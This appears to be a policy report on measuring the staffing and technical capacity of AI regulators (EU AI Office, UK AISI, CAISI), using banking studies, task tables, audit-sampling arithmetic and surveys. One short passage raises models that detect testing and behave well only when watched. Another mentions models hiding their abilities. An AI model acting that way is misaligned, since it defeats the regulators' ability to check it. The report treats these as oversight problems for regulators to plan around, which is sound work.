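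According to the review, the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking sector assets grew by 37%. Headcount figures would therefore have given some warning about the system as a whole, but they could not have shown that one fast-growing bank had 31 unresolved problems. The review also cited weaker rules and a shift toward less assertive supervision as causes, neither of which would appear in a staffing table.

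*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 to measure the effects of more assertive supervision. In these records, supervisors anticipated most failures in the year before they happened. Federal examiners tend to give lower ratings than state examiners for the same financial performance. The two take turns leading examinations at some banks, so which of these banks had the stricter examiner early in the 2008 crisis was close to random.

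Banks with stricter supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4% in the main sample. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurer less, by about 9% of the bank's assets against an average loss of 23%. Banks under stricter supervision also lent less during the crisis, which is a real drawback. The main weakness of this comparison is that federal and state examiners may differ in skill or resources as well as strictness.

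More failures were a sign of weaker supervision in the S&L district and of stricter supervision here. A regulator that closes hopeless banks promptly can look worse for a few years than one that lets them continue. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it looked harder for incidents and so recorded more of them.

Strict supervision also changes the information everybody else uses. Correia and colleagues found that banks often revised their published accounts just after an examination, and that these revisions could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. An AI developer's safety documents may likewise look reassuring partly because nobody has checked them.

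### Applying the evidence to AI oversight

The banking and drug studies measure the effects of changing staffing or strictness at regulators that already had legal powers, trained people and established methods, so they do not show how many staff a new body needs. Two supervisors were clearly too few for almost 500 S&Ls, but the earlier number may also have been too low.

The bank estimates are a poor guide to what more staff would achieve in AI oversight. Doubling supervisory hours cut severe stress at banks by almost half, and the AI Office's safety unit would double in size if it received all 38 proposed posts. But bank supervisors' hours have an effect because supervisors can stop a bank from growing or make it sell assets, and have long practice in deciding when to do so. The AI Office has been using its formal powers only since August 2026. UK AISI might find more faults with twice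 as many testers, but the developer would still decide whether to repair them.

The S&L study is probably the most useful one for AI, because it shows what can happen when an oversight body suddenly loses experienced people. The three officials the White House planned to take from CAISI in October 2026 make up about 9% of its estimated 33 staff. If they lead its testing, CAISI could lose much more than 9% of its competence. An assessor should ask which tests CAISI could still run without them.

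Nobody knows whether AI developers take more risks when oversight weakens, as savings and loans (S&Ls) did. Economists could answer this for banks because every bank reports its loans, capital and losses on a standard form several times a year. Frontier developers publish safety documents in their own formats and on their own schedules, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has become less careful.

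No comparable study of AI oversight bodies seems to exist, and one would be hard to run because there are so few bodies, developers and serious incidents to compare.

An oversight body could produce better evidence by choosing some of its tests at random. The Bank of Italy has done this with bank examinations, and a study cited by Correia and colleagues found that banks admitted to more bad loans after an unexpected examination. UK AISI could keep testing every major model and randomly choose which minor releases also get a full test. In a hypothetical example, it tests 20 of 40 minor releases in a year, and outsiders later find serious faults in 5 of the tested models and 10 of the untested ones. That difference could easily be chance. After three years at the same rates, the totals would be 15 of 60 tested models and 30 of 60 untested ones, which would be good evidence that the testing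 was making models safer.

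## Working out how much capacity a regulator needs

None of this evidence gives a staffing target for an AI oversight body. Calling a body too small requires a standard, and people often choose parity with developers in staff, money or skill. An assessor could instead add up the work in the body's mandate, calculate how much auditing would give a sufficient chance of catching violations, or estimate the smallest team that could question any claim a developer makes. These standards can give very different answers for the same body.

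### When a regulator needs parity

Most oversight work doesn't require parity, because a developer can double its spending without making its models any harder to check. The case for parity is strongest where the regulator has to reproduce a frontier result. Suppose a developer claims that a new training method makes a model refuse to help with weapons. Testers can check whether the finished model refuses, but to find out whether the method was responsible, somebody has to train a comparison model without it. That takes engineers like the developer's and a lot of computing power. If the original training run cost $500 million and a convincing comparison cost a tenth of that (invented figures), the experiment would cost $50 million, more than three times CAISI's funding for 2026.

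To measure the most a model can do, a regulator may also need a few evaluators as skilled as the developer's best, though not as many as the developer has. Weaker evaluators may report that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack when better ones would have got it to do so.

A legal right of access to a developer's systems could make it cheaper for a regulator to match the developer's technical capacity. The EU's rules let the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which might allow the Commission's experts to run some experiments on the developer's machines. The experts would still need enough skill to design the experiments and notice any interference by the developer.

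### Adding up the tasks

A needs-based estimate starts with the regulator's tasks. The assessor estimates how often each task comes up and how many weeks of work it takes each time, then divides the total weeks of work per year by the number of weeks one person works in a year. The table does this with invented figures for an imaginary regulator that oversees 30 models.

| Task | Times a year | Person-weeks each | Person-weeks a year |
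|---|---|---|---|
| Review the safety documents for a model | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Request information and analyse the reply | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Evaluate a model | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Investigate an incident | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Bring a case and defend it in court | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| Develop and maintain test methods | Continuous | – | 700 |
| Total | | | 2,090 |

At 44 working weeks a year, this takes about 48 people. Adding one manager or administrator for every five of them brings the total to 57.

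This method lets anyone who disagrees with the total say which row is wrong. It also shows which assumptions matter. If each evaluation took 120 weeks instead of 60, the regulator would need 73 people. If it evaluated all 30 models, it would need 90 people.

The method's weakness is that whoever writes the list of tasks has a lot of control over the answer. Counting duties also doesn't show how much work they involve. Transformer reported in 2025 that the EU AI Office had well over 100 responsibilities, but these include both one-off jobs, such as publishing a template, and ongoing ones, such as testing models.

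### The $84 million estimate for CAISI

The most detailed public estimate of this kind comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It grouped the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI into four workstreams and estimated how many staff each would need. It assumed that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year, which is a $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. Dividing each workstream's cost by $350,000 gives a rough number of posts.

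| Workstream | Cost per year | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The rest is for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. One support post for every six to ten technical posts would add 15 to 25 people and bring the staff bill to between $57 million and $61 million. Adding overhead, contracts and computing, as the earlier estimate of CAISI's staff did, raises that by about 30%, to between $74 million and $79 million.

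IFP's total of "up to $84M" is $5 million to $10 million more than the published rates produce. One support post for every four technical posts, or higher pay for senior researchers, would account for the difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the staffing figures.

The estimate is most sensitive to the cost of a post. If each post cost $500,000 instead of $350,000, the same plan would cost $120 million. The plan's separate 10% for overhead may be too generous. IFP's multiplier of 1.8 probably already includes much of that overhead, because IFP based it on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. Without the 10%, the total at $350,000 a post would be about $76 million.

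The number of people each task needs is harder to check. IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. These are sensible sources, but UK AISI's size reflects what the British government chose to fund as well as what the work requires, so the comparison partly measures parity with another body instead of need. CAISI could also employ fewer people if some of the capacity exists elsewhere. The Energy Department, for example, could help build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

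The estimate depends most on which tasks are included. IFP's "limited" version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, enough for about 57 people at the same rates. It would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and backdoors. It would not run AI hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it would do much less with industry and on international standards. Someone who thinks CAISI's job is to test models could reasonably conclude that it needs $26 million and that most of the other $58 million would pay for useful extras. The Action Plan recommends these tasks but doesn't require them, so it doesn't settle how much CAISI needs.

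IFP has an interest in the estimate, which it published in an article arguing for a larger CAISI. Some of the evaluation organisations it consulted might also win part of the roughly $7 million a year that the larger plan sets aside for contracts and grants. This is a reason to ask people with no stake in CAISI to make their own estimates of the staff each task needs. IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on UK AISI. That is ten times the estimate based on CAISI's tasks.

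Representative Obernolte told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needs "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop. That is 19% more than IFP's estimate of $84 million and, at IFP's rates, would pay for about 220 posts instead of 185. Obernolte's similar figure only weakly supports IFP's, because he gave no list of tasks and may have known of the earlier estimate. Zoe Lofgren said she would have supported his withdrawn amendment for the same amount and wanted to work with the chairman to find the right number.

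Neither figure applies to the EU AI Office, which needs staff to fine companies and defend the fines in court. CAISI doesn't need such staff, but it studies Chinese models for American intelligence agencies, which is outside the AI Office's mandate.

### The calls for 200 and 160 staff in the EU

The demand for 200 staff comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), a December 2024 opinion article which said that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have over 200 people by the end of 2025. Voss noted that the Commission had promised that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would reach 200 by the same date. He also noted that the UK institute had over 150 staff, five times the roughly 30 people then working on the AI Act in Brussels.

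Voss mentioned the kinds of expertise the office would need, such as knowledge of every systemic risk, the market and the law. But he did not estimate how much work any of them involved, so his figure of 200 staff is a demand for parity with another regulator. The comparison with the platform team is reasonable as a political argument, since the Commission gave both teams the job of supervising very large technology companies, but it doesn't show that the two jobs need the same number of people.

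The figure of 160 is harder to trace. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report of 8 September, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 people by 2030. This may be the letter that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, signed that summer. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes that letter as a call for the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers, but does not mention a staffing figure.

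The figure of 160 is older than the Czech report. In May 2026 Christoph attributed it to Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That suggests Pour Demain made some comparison between staffing and tasks. But neither Christoph nor AI Founders gives a breakdown, so the figure should not count as a needs-based estimate until someone produces the list of tasks behind it. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the work will probably take over 150 people, but it doesn't show how that figure was derived either.

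The AI Office's hiring plans for 2025 would also have brought it to about 160 people, but that figure covers the whole office, including staff who do not supervise models. The demand for 160 people may be more ambitious than the demand for 200. If the 160 applies only to the safety unit, which had 38 people in July, it would more than quadruple that unit. The 200 applies to two units that had 72 people between them, so it would nearly triple them.

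The Commission's own requests are more clearly linked to tasks. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire 53 people to take on centralised enforcement and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. According to Soares, the Commission later proposed 38 posts, also for new enforcement tasks. An assessor should ask which tasks the 53 covered, and whether the office dropped some of those tasks or found the other 15 people elsewhere. These figures would cover only the extra work, so they do not show whether the office had enough people for its existing duties.

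### The chance of catching a violation

A regulator can also decide how likely it should be to catch a company that breaks the rules, then work out how many audits that takes. Suppose 3 of 30 models break a rule and the regulator chooses which models to audit at random. There are 4,060 possible sets of 3 models, and if the regulator audits 6 models, 2,024 of those sets fall entirely within the 24 it doesn't audit. The audits therefore have about a 50% chance of including at least one violator. With 10 audits, the chance rises to about 72%.

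To detect a violation, the auditors must recognise it as well as include the violator in their sample. If they recognise half of the violations they examine, 6 audits give a 27% chance of detection. This is slightly more than half of the 50% chance of including a violator, because the sample sometimes contains two or three violators and the auditors get more than one chance. The figures in the table are exact, assuming that the auditors' chances of recognising each violation are independent.

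| Models audited | Chance of including a violator | Detected if auditors recognise 90% | Detected if they recognise 50% | Detected if they recognise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 46% | 27% | 17% |
| 10 | 72% | 67% | 43% | 27% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.9% | 88% | 66% |

Expertise can make up for doing fewer audits. Six audits by people who recognise 90% of violations are slightly more likely to detect a violation than ten audits by people who recognise half. Similarly, ten thorough audits that detect 90% of violations are about as good as quick audits of all 30 models that detect 30%.

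The AI Office could audit a few models thoroughly or every model quickly. Auditing every model is feasible because the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Thorough audits would probably produce better evidence for a court, while quick audits would at least show the office what each company was doing.

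Skilled auditors also make fewer false accusations. A random sample of 10 models contains, on average, one violator and nine compliant models. If auditors recognise 90% of violations but wrongly accuse 10% of compliant models, they will make as many false accusations as correct ones. Hiring more auditors of the same skill would increase both kinds of accusation.

A real regulator would not choose all its audits at random. AI Founders expects the AI Office to rely on complaints because it has so few people. That makes sense for violations that customers can see, but nobody outside a company would complain about a safety test that it never ran. Concentrating on the most alarming risks would also leave fewer resources for the others. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist devoting all its enforcement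 resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. Choosing a few audits at random would give every company and every kind of risk some chance of attention.

The sampling approach connects staffing to something the public cares about and shows when further audits would add little. Its drawback is that it depends on how many models break the rules, which nobody knows. The recognition rate is easier to measure with test cases that contain known violations.

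### Making violations unprofitable

Detection also deters companies from breaking rules. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if its probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what it would gain by breaking the rule. That probability is lower than the chance that the regulator catches at least one of several violators.

Under the AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If it could earn an extra €100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment, the fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one third. To exceed that chance, a regulator overseeing 30 models would have to audit at least 21 of them if its auditors recognised half of violations, or 12 if they recognised 90%.

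Higher penalties can substitute for staff. Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. At that rate, the same company would risk a €600 million fine, and 11 audits by the weaker auditors would be enough.

These calculations assume that every detected violation leads to the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the company for only half the violations it detected, the expected fine would be only €75 million even if the weaker auditors examined all 30 models. More staff would not increase that amount unless they also improved the recognition rate or the Commission's willingness to act.

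The condition leaves out some things that matter to companies, such as their reputation and the risk that the Commission orders a model off the market. It also has little bearing on companies that break a rule by mistake. UK AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so they would have to deter developers by other means, such as publishing what they find.

### The smallest team that can question any claim

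A minimum team needs enough expertise to question any technical claim a developer makes, but not enough people to audit every model. This standard suits a new regulator because one very good specialist can advise on every developer's claims in her field. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* made a similar argument in the office's first months. It praised the UK institute for hiring, within three months of its foundation, people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier AI companies, and contrasted this with the two senior vacancies at the AI Office.

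Such a team could start with the areas in which developers make claims, for example cyberattacks, biology, autonomous agents, safeguards, the security of model weights and training methods. Six specialists, one per area, would be enough only until one left. If each independently had a 25% chance of leaving within a year and the regulator could not replace anyone, the chance of still covering all six areas at the end of the year would be 18%. With two people in each area it would be 68%, and with three, 91%. So the minimum is probably closer to 18 specialists than six, plus the engineers and lawyers they need.

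The 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit may well be enough to meet this standard, depending on what they know. But even if they can question any claim, they may not have time to question all of them, so the office could meet the minimum and still fall far behind on its audits. The minimum team is best used as a floor, with the task list or the detection rate used to estimate how many more people the regulator needs.

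### What lowers or raises the need

Disclosure duties can save a regulator a lot of work. Companies have to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Without this duty, the Commission's AI Office would have to find out itself who was training such a model. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote that no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model.

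The AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, show how a regulator can shift work to companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The office could reuse much of one request for all of them, while each company had to prepare its own answer. Someone still has to read the replies, though. If each reply took one person two weeks to read, 30 replies would take 60 person-weeks, more than one person's working year.

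Outside auditors can reduce how many testers a regulator needs. For the imaginary regulator above, suppose developers had to pay independent auditors for the ten evaluations, and checking each one took the regulator 15 weeks instead of 60. It would then need about 45 people instead of 57. The saving depends on the auditors' quality and independence, so the regulator would have to keep enough testers to repeat some of their work. The AI Office's scientific panel will also advise on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

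Who bears the burden of proof may matter even more. Drug companies have to show that their products are safe, so the regulator can refuse approval if the evidence is weak. If the regulator has to show that a product is dangerous, weak evidence helps the company instead. The AI Office has to substantiate its concern before it can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, so it needs more testing capacity than it would if developers had to prove their safeguards worked before releasing a model.

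A regulator needs more capacity when it takes on new tasks. For example, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, published by the Council of the EU, would have the AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox from 2028. A regulator also needs more capacity when developers release models faster. If the number of models doubles from 30 to 60 and the regulator still audits 10 a year, each model's chance of an audit falls from 33% to 17%.

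Missing test methods are a harder problem, because the regulator has to do research before it can audit. Auditing more models does not help if the regulator cannot recognise a violation. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that laws in several countries relied on evaluations that were unreliable or did not exist, though methods have improved since then.

Models that behave differently during tests could also undermine the sampling calculation. Two independent tests that each detect half of violations would together detect 75%. But if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves well each time, repeating the test will not help. The regulator would need other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use or an examination of its internal workings. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that access to model weights and infrastructure is particularly important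 for finding systemic risks that testers cannot identify by querying a model from outside. Analysing weights would require specialists, who may be harder to hire than people who can run a standard test.

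## Surveys and self-assessments by regulators

Estimates of the capacity gap depend on facts that outsiders rarely see. Lawyers wrote about the EU AI Office's first formal requests for information soon after it sent them in August 2026, but only its staff know whether they considered other requests and dropped them for lack of time. Only regulators can report which cases they did not open, which tasks they left undone and which skills they needed but lacked. Assessors therefore have to ask regulators and judge how reliable their answers are.

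### Why the answers are biased

A regulator that wants more money has a reason to describe itself as overstretched. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR against many of the largest technology companies, was seeking more money for a wider role in June 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the commission had received 11,091 new cases and resolved 10,510, and that its staff had grown from 213 in early 2024 to 251. These figures are better evidence than the request because they come from records. The commission received 581 more cases than it resolved, although its staff had grown by 18%, but this doesn't establish whether it needs more people or simpler procedures.

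A regulator defending its record has an incentive to overstate its technical capacity. If its head tells a parliamentary inquiry that her staff could not understand a developer's test results, somebody will ask why she didn't say so earlier. The same regulator might complain of understaffing during budget talks and claim to be ready after an incident, so an assessor should record when it gave each answer and who was asking.

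Staff can also give honest answers that are wrong, because someone who has never looked for a hidden backdoor in a model may not know how hard it is to find one. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their measured performance. Self-ratings accounted for about 8% of the variance in performance. People judged themselves more accurately on specific skills and familiar tasks, but testing frontier models is unfamiliar work for most regulators. This research is about individuals, so it may not apply to an answer that an organisation prepares together.

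A regulator's answer to a survey is less informative if the regulator would probably give it whether or not it were true. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all regulators lack resources, and that 95% of those say so, but 80% of regulators with enough resources also claim to lack them. A regulator's claim to lack resources then raises the probability that it does from 50% to only 54%. A claim to have enough is more informative, because it has an 80% chance of being true. Assessors should therefore give more weight to answers that go against the respondent's interest.

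### The data protection surveys

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, has repeatedly collected figures on its members' budgets and staff and asked whether those resources are enough. Its *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) lists earlier rounds in 2019, 2020 and 2021, all at the request of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee or the European Commission.

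In the 2021 round, only four of 29 authorities (Austria, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Cyprus) said they had adequate resources for their caseloads, according to Compliance Week. In 2022, 77% of authorities said they had too little money and 87% said they had too few staff. The two rounds don't show a trend, because the 2021 figure covers resources in general while the 2022 figures cover money and staff separately. Because so many authorities reported shortages, the answers also don't show which ones are worst off.

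Budget figures can help an assessor interpret the answers and decide which ones to follow up. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, found that Hungary's authority lost over €1 million of its budget between 2020 and 2021, yet it was one of the four that reported adequate resources. Perhaps its 2020 budget included a large one-off purchase, or perhaps the authority did not want to criticise the government. Greece, Luxembourg and Slovakia also made cuts, but their authorities were not among the four.

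The 2021 report warned that a lack of resources for cross-border cases could have "tangible consequences for citizens", according to a summary by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD (2021). A count of the cross-border cases each authority had declined or delayed, with reasons, would have been stronger evidence.

The surveyed authorities also share an interest in the result. The EDPB published its 2022 survey on 5 September and, a week later, an open letter about its own 2023 budget. Their interest doesn't make the answers false. In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also reported that shortages of money and staff prevented data protection authorities from fully carrying out their mandates, and warned that the AI Act would add to their work. But FRA was reporting the authorities' own experiences, so its findings are only partly independent of the EDPB's.

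### Early surveys of AI capacity in the United Kingdom

In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, an early study of whether regulators were ready for AI, commissioned by the British government's Office for AI. The study used interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. The interviewees described gaps in knowledge and skills, weak coordination between regulators, difficulty managing change, a shortage of resources, and trouble attracting and keeping talented people. The study found these gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in individual organisations and among the people taking part.

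Interviews are a good way to find out what help regulators want, and these produced some specific requests, such as a shared vocabulary for AI and a map of the risks in each sector, but they are a poor way to measure capacity. The study's summary describes common difficulties without saying how many regulators had each one, so nobody could measure progress by repeating the study. It also covers both regulators' ability to regulate AI and their use of AI in their own work. A regulator that buys AI software to sort complaints may be no better at judging whether a bank's AI is safe.

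The Turing Institute's main recommendation was a shared hub to pool expertise and train regulators' staff. It said the hub should be at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The institute itself fits that description, so it too may have had an interest in the survey's answers.

In February 2024 the government asked a group of regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, to publish their strategic approach to AI by the end of April. It asked them to compare their current capability with what they thought they would need, and to explain how they were getting the right skills. This is better than asking whether a regulator feels ready, because the regulator needs a standard to measure itself against. But each regulator chose its own standard and format, so the published updates are hard to compare. Regulators had a reason to mention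 gaps, because the government had just announced £10 million to improve their AI skills. They also had a reason to leave out serious weaknesses, because the companies they regulate could read the updates.

Later British plans put more emphasis on growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, written for the government by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, recommended that all regulators report annually on how they had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI. Such a report could be complete without mentioning any tests that the regulator was unable to run.

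The 2022 study and the 2024 updates are now useful mainly as examples of method. They mostly covered how existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, and models have changed too much since then for the answers to describe regulators' current capacity.

### What governments must report under Article 70

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires governments to assess and report every two years whether their national AI authorities have adequate money and staff. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, governments must also review their authorities' needs every year, so each should have made a newer assessment in 2026, though it did not have to send one to the Commission.

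The article also sets a standard for these assessments by requiring each authority to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. A useful report would give the number of full-time-equivalent staff and vacancies in each field.

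In the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a letter dated 25 June 2025, director-general Roberto Viola requested the reports in one sentence, without a template. He asked much more detailed questions about the authorities' legal basis and when governments expected to adopt any missing laws. He also asked how governments would provide enough competent staff for their notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify high-risk AI. He asked no similar question about staffing for market surveillance authorities, which investigate AI systems already on sale.

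Governments write the Article 70 reports, so the bias runs in the opposite direction from that in data protection authorities' reports to the EDPB. A government that tells the Commission its AI authority is short of staff admits that it has not met its own obligation under Article 70, whereas a data protection authority that reports a shortage to the EDPB may help its case for a bigger budget. An assessor who could get both the government's report and the AI authority's own view could use the differences to decide where to look more closely.

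None of the first reports seems to be public. The Commission has to pass the information to the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, for discussion and possible recommendations, but Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish it. In June 2026 the Commission's page on the Board listed two documents the Board had endorsed, one about medical devices and the other about the code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither dealt with national resources. Assessors could look for the reports in public registers of correspondence, such as the Estonian ministry's register that contains Viola's letter, or request them from the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents.

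Some governments may have had little to report because they had not yet chosen the authorities whose staff they would count. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline, most member states were behind schedule and many had not announced which authorities they would choose. Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries out of 27 in March 2026.

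A missing report is weak evidence that a country lacks capable people. In an open letter published by epicenter.works, 31 civil-society organisations blamed the delays partly on pressure to postpone the Act, which they said made governments fear that their preparations would be wasted.

The little public information about national resources comes from a March 2025 meeting of the AI Board. The European Commission had surveyed governments about their plans beforehand, and its minutes, *AI Board meeting* (2025), record that members mentioned resource problems and difficulty finding technical experts. The minutes do not name the countries, and the AI Office said it would share a summary of the survey with the Board's members. Confidentiality may have made the members more candid, but it also means outsiders can't check what they said.

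An outside estimate can show whether a government's claim is plausible. In December 2025 slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission estimated that national authorities would need a combined 117 full-time-equivalent staff, an average of 4.3 per member state, to supervise AI systems that developers build on their own models and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. If a large country had reported in 2025 that two people were adequate for all its duties under the Act, this estimate would have been a good reason to doubt the report.

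The Commission used the estimate to argue for taking over this work, so it had a reason not to make the number too low. It expected to need 53 FTEs for the same work and planned to move 15 of them from other duties, so it requested new posts only for the remaining 38.

### Writing better questions

None of these exercises measures how well the EU AI Office, UK AISI or CAISI can test frontier models. An assessor surveying those bodies could avoid many of the problems above by asking about specific work. The table gives three weak questions and a better version of each.

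| Weak question | Improved question |
|---|---|
| Do you have enough staff to carry out your duties? | Which tasks on this list did you postpone, shorten or drop in the past 12 months? For each one, was the main cause staff, money, access, legal powers or a choice of priorities, and how many person-weeks would the task have taken? |
| How confident are you that you can evaluate frontier models? | Which model did your own staff most recently test for cyberattack capabilities? Who designed the test, how long did it take, and what did they conclude? |
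| Do your staff have the right AI skills? | For each task on this list, how many of your staff could start next Monday without outside help? When did each of them last do it? |

Almost any regulator can answer the weak questions with "no", "fairly confident" and "mostly", and nobody could prove those answers wrong. Answers to the improved questions include dates and model names, which an assessor can check against records. They also separate causes that need different remedies. For example, a regulator that dropped a test because a developer refused access doesn't need more engineers.

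Requiring regulators to give an example from the past year of a task they say they can do makes exaggeration harder, but it is unfair to those whose staff have had no chance to do the task. The questionnaire should therefore offer "did not arise" as a separate answer from "could not do it". It should also offer "don't know", since otherwise people will guess.

Managers and technical staff should answer separately. Managers know which cases the regulator turned away and which posts are empty, while testers know whether the tests work. Suppose four of five managers say the regulator could test a new model for cyberattack capabilities within a month, but only three of twelve testers agree. Combining the answers would give 7 out of 17, or 41%, and hide the disagreement. The testers might know that their software doesn't work with the new model, or the managers might have just hired an outside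 firm that the testers haven't heard about.

Technical staff will answer less frankly if their director can identify them. In a unit of 38 people, the job title "senior cybersecurity tester" may describe only one person. The assessor should collect answers directly from staff and publish results only for groups of at least five.

A short practical exercise can reveal gaps that people don't know they have. The assessor could write a safety document for an imaginary model, put ten faults in it and give a few staff 90 minutes to find them. One fault might be a claim about safeguards that rests on a single attempt to break them. Beforehand, the staff and their managers should each predict how many faults the staff will find. The assessor should use a new document each time and choose the participants at random, because managers would otherwise send their best people.

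If the group predicts eight and finds four, its members are probably overconfident about this kind of work. But the result is much too rough for ranking regulators. If the ten faults are treated as a random sample of the faults in real documents, a score of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true detection rate. An exercise this short can identify a serious weakness but can't distinguish a fairly good team from a very good one.

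The assessor can also test whether people claim knowledge they can't have by asking about something that doesn't exist. Psychologists sometimes include a few invented items when they ask people how familiar they are with a list of things. A questionnaire for testers could list one invented evaluation method among nine real ones. If half the testers say they have used it, their other answers need checking.

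### A worked example with eight claims and three records

In a hypothetical example, a regulator receives a list of ten tasks and says it is ready to do eight of them. The assessor asks for evidence from the past 12 months, such as a dated report, test logs or a letter to a developer, and the regulator can provide it for three.

| Task | Says it is ready | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Review a developer's safety document | Yes | A signed review that identifies faults |
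| Draft a request for information | Yes | The request and the reply |
| Test for cyberattack capabilities | Yes | A test report and logs |
| Test for help with biological weapons | Yes | Nothing by its own staff, because a contractor did the test |
| Test a model's safeguards | Yes | Slides, but no test records |
| Supervise an outside evaluator | Yes | A contract, but no sign that anyone checked the work |
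| Investigate an incident | Yes | No incident occurred |
| Defend a fine in court | Yes | No case arose |
| Check the security of model weights | No | Nothing |
| Detect a model that hides its abilities | No | Nothing |

The assessor should publish both figures in the same sentence: "The regulator rates itself ready for eight of ten tasks and has documented three of them in the past year." An average of 5.5 would be meaningless because it doesn't correspond to any set of tasks. Publishing only the eight would rely entirely on the regulator's word, while the three alone would imply that it had failed at the other seven, although two of those never came up and it did not claim to be ready for another two.

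A second sentence should explain why the figures differ. Two of the regulator's five undocumented claims were about tasks that did not arise. The other three were about work that took place, but without adequate evidence that the regulator's own staff could do it. Of the tasks the regulator claimed to be ready for, six arose, and it documented its readiness for three of them.

The remedies differ too. For the safeguards test, the regulator may only need to find its records. If the records are confidential, the assessor can inspect them in private and note that the public can't see them. For the biological weapons test, the regulator should either show that its own people could repeat the contractor's work or change its answer to "ready with outside help". The assessor can use exercises to check the two tasks that never arose, for example by giving staff the logs of an invented incident. The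 assessor should put those results in a separate column, because doing well in an exercise is weaker evidence than doing well in a real investigation.

The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that a year later the regulator says it is ready for only six tasks but can document five. Its self-assessment is more likely to have fallen because its staff did more of the work and found out how hard some of it was than because the regulator became less capable.

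## Audits and peer reviews by outside bodies

Audits make exaggeration harder than surveys do, because surveys mostly record what a regulator believes about itself. An auditor assesses the regulator against stated criteria, reads its records and gives evidence for each finding, and the regulator then responds in public. However, an audit doesn't cover anything outside its criteria.

### The audit of American financial regulators

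The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how seven federal regulators oversee the use of AI in financial services. GAO worked on it for 18 months under auditing standards that require sufficient evidence for every finding. Four of the seven regulators check the financial health of banks and credit unions. GAO compared these four regulators' guidance on managing faulty financial models with a NIST framework of good practices for organisations that build or use AI.

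The guidance from the three banking regulators broadly matched the framework. The guidance from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) covered too little for a meaningful comparison. It dealt only with models of interest rate risk, and the agency had last updated it in October 2016.

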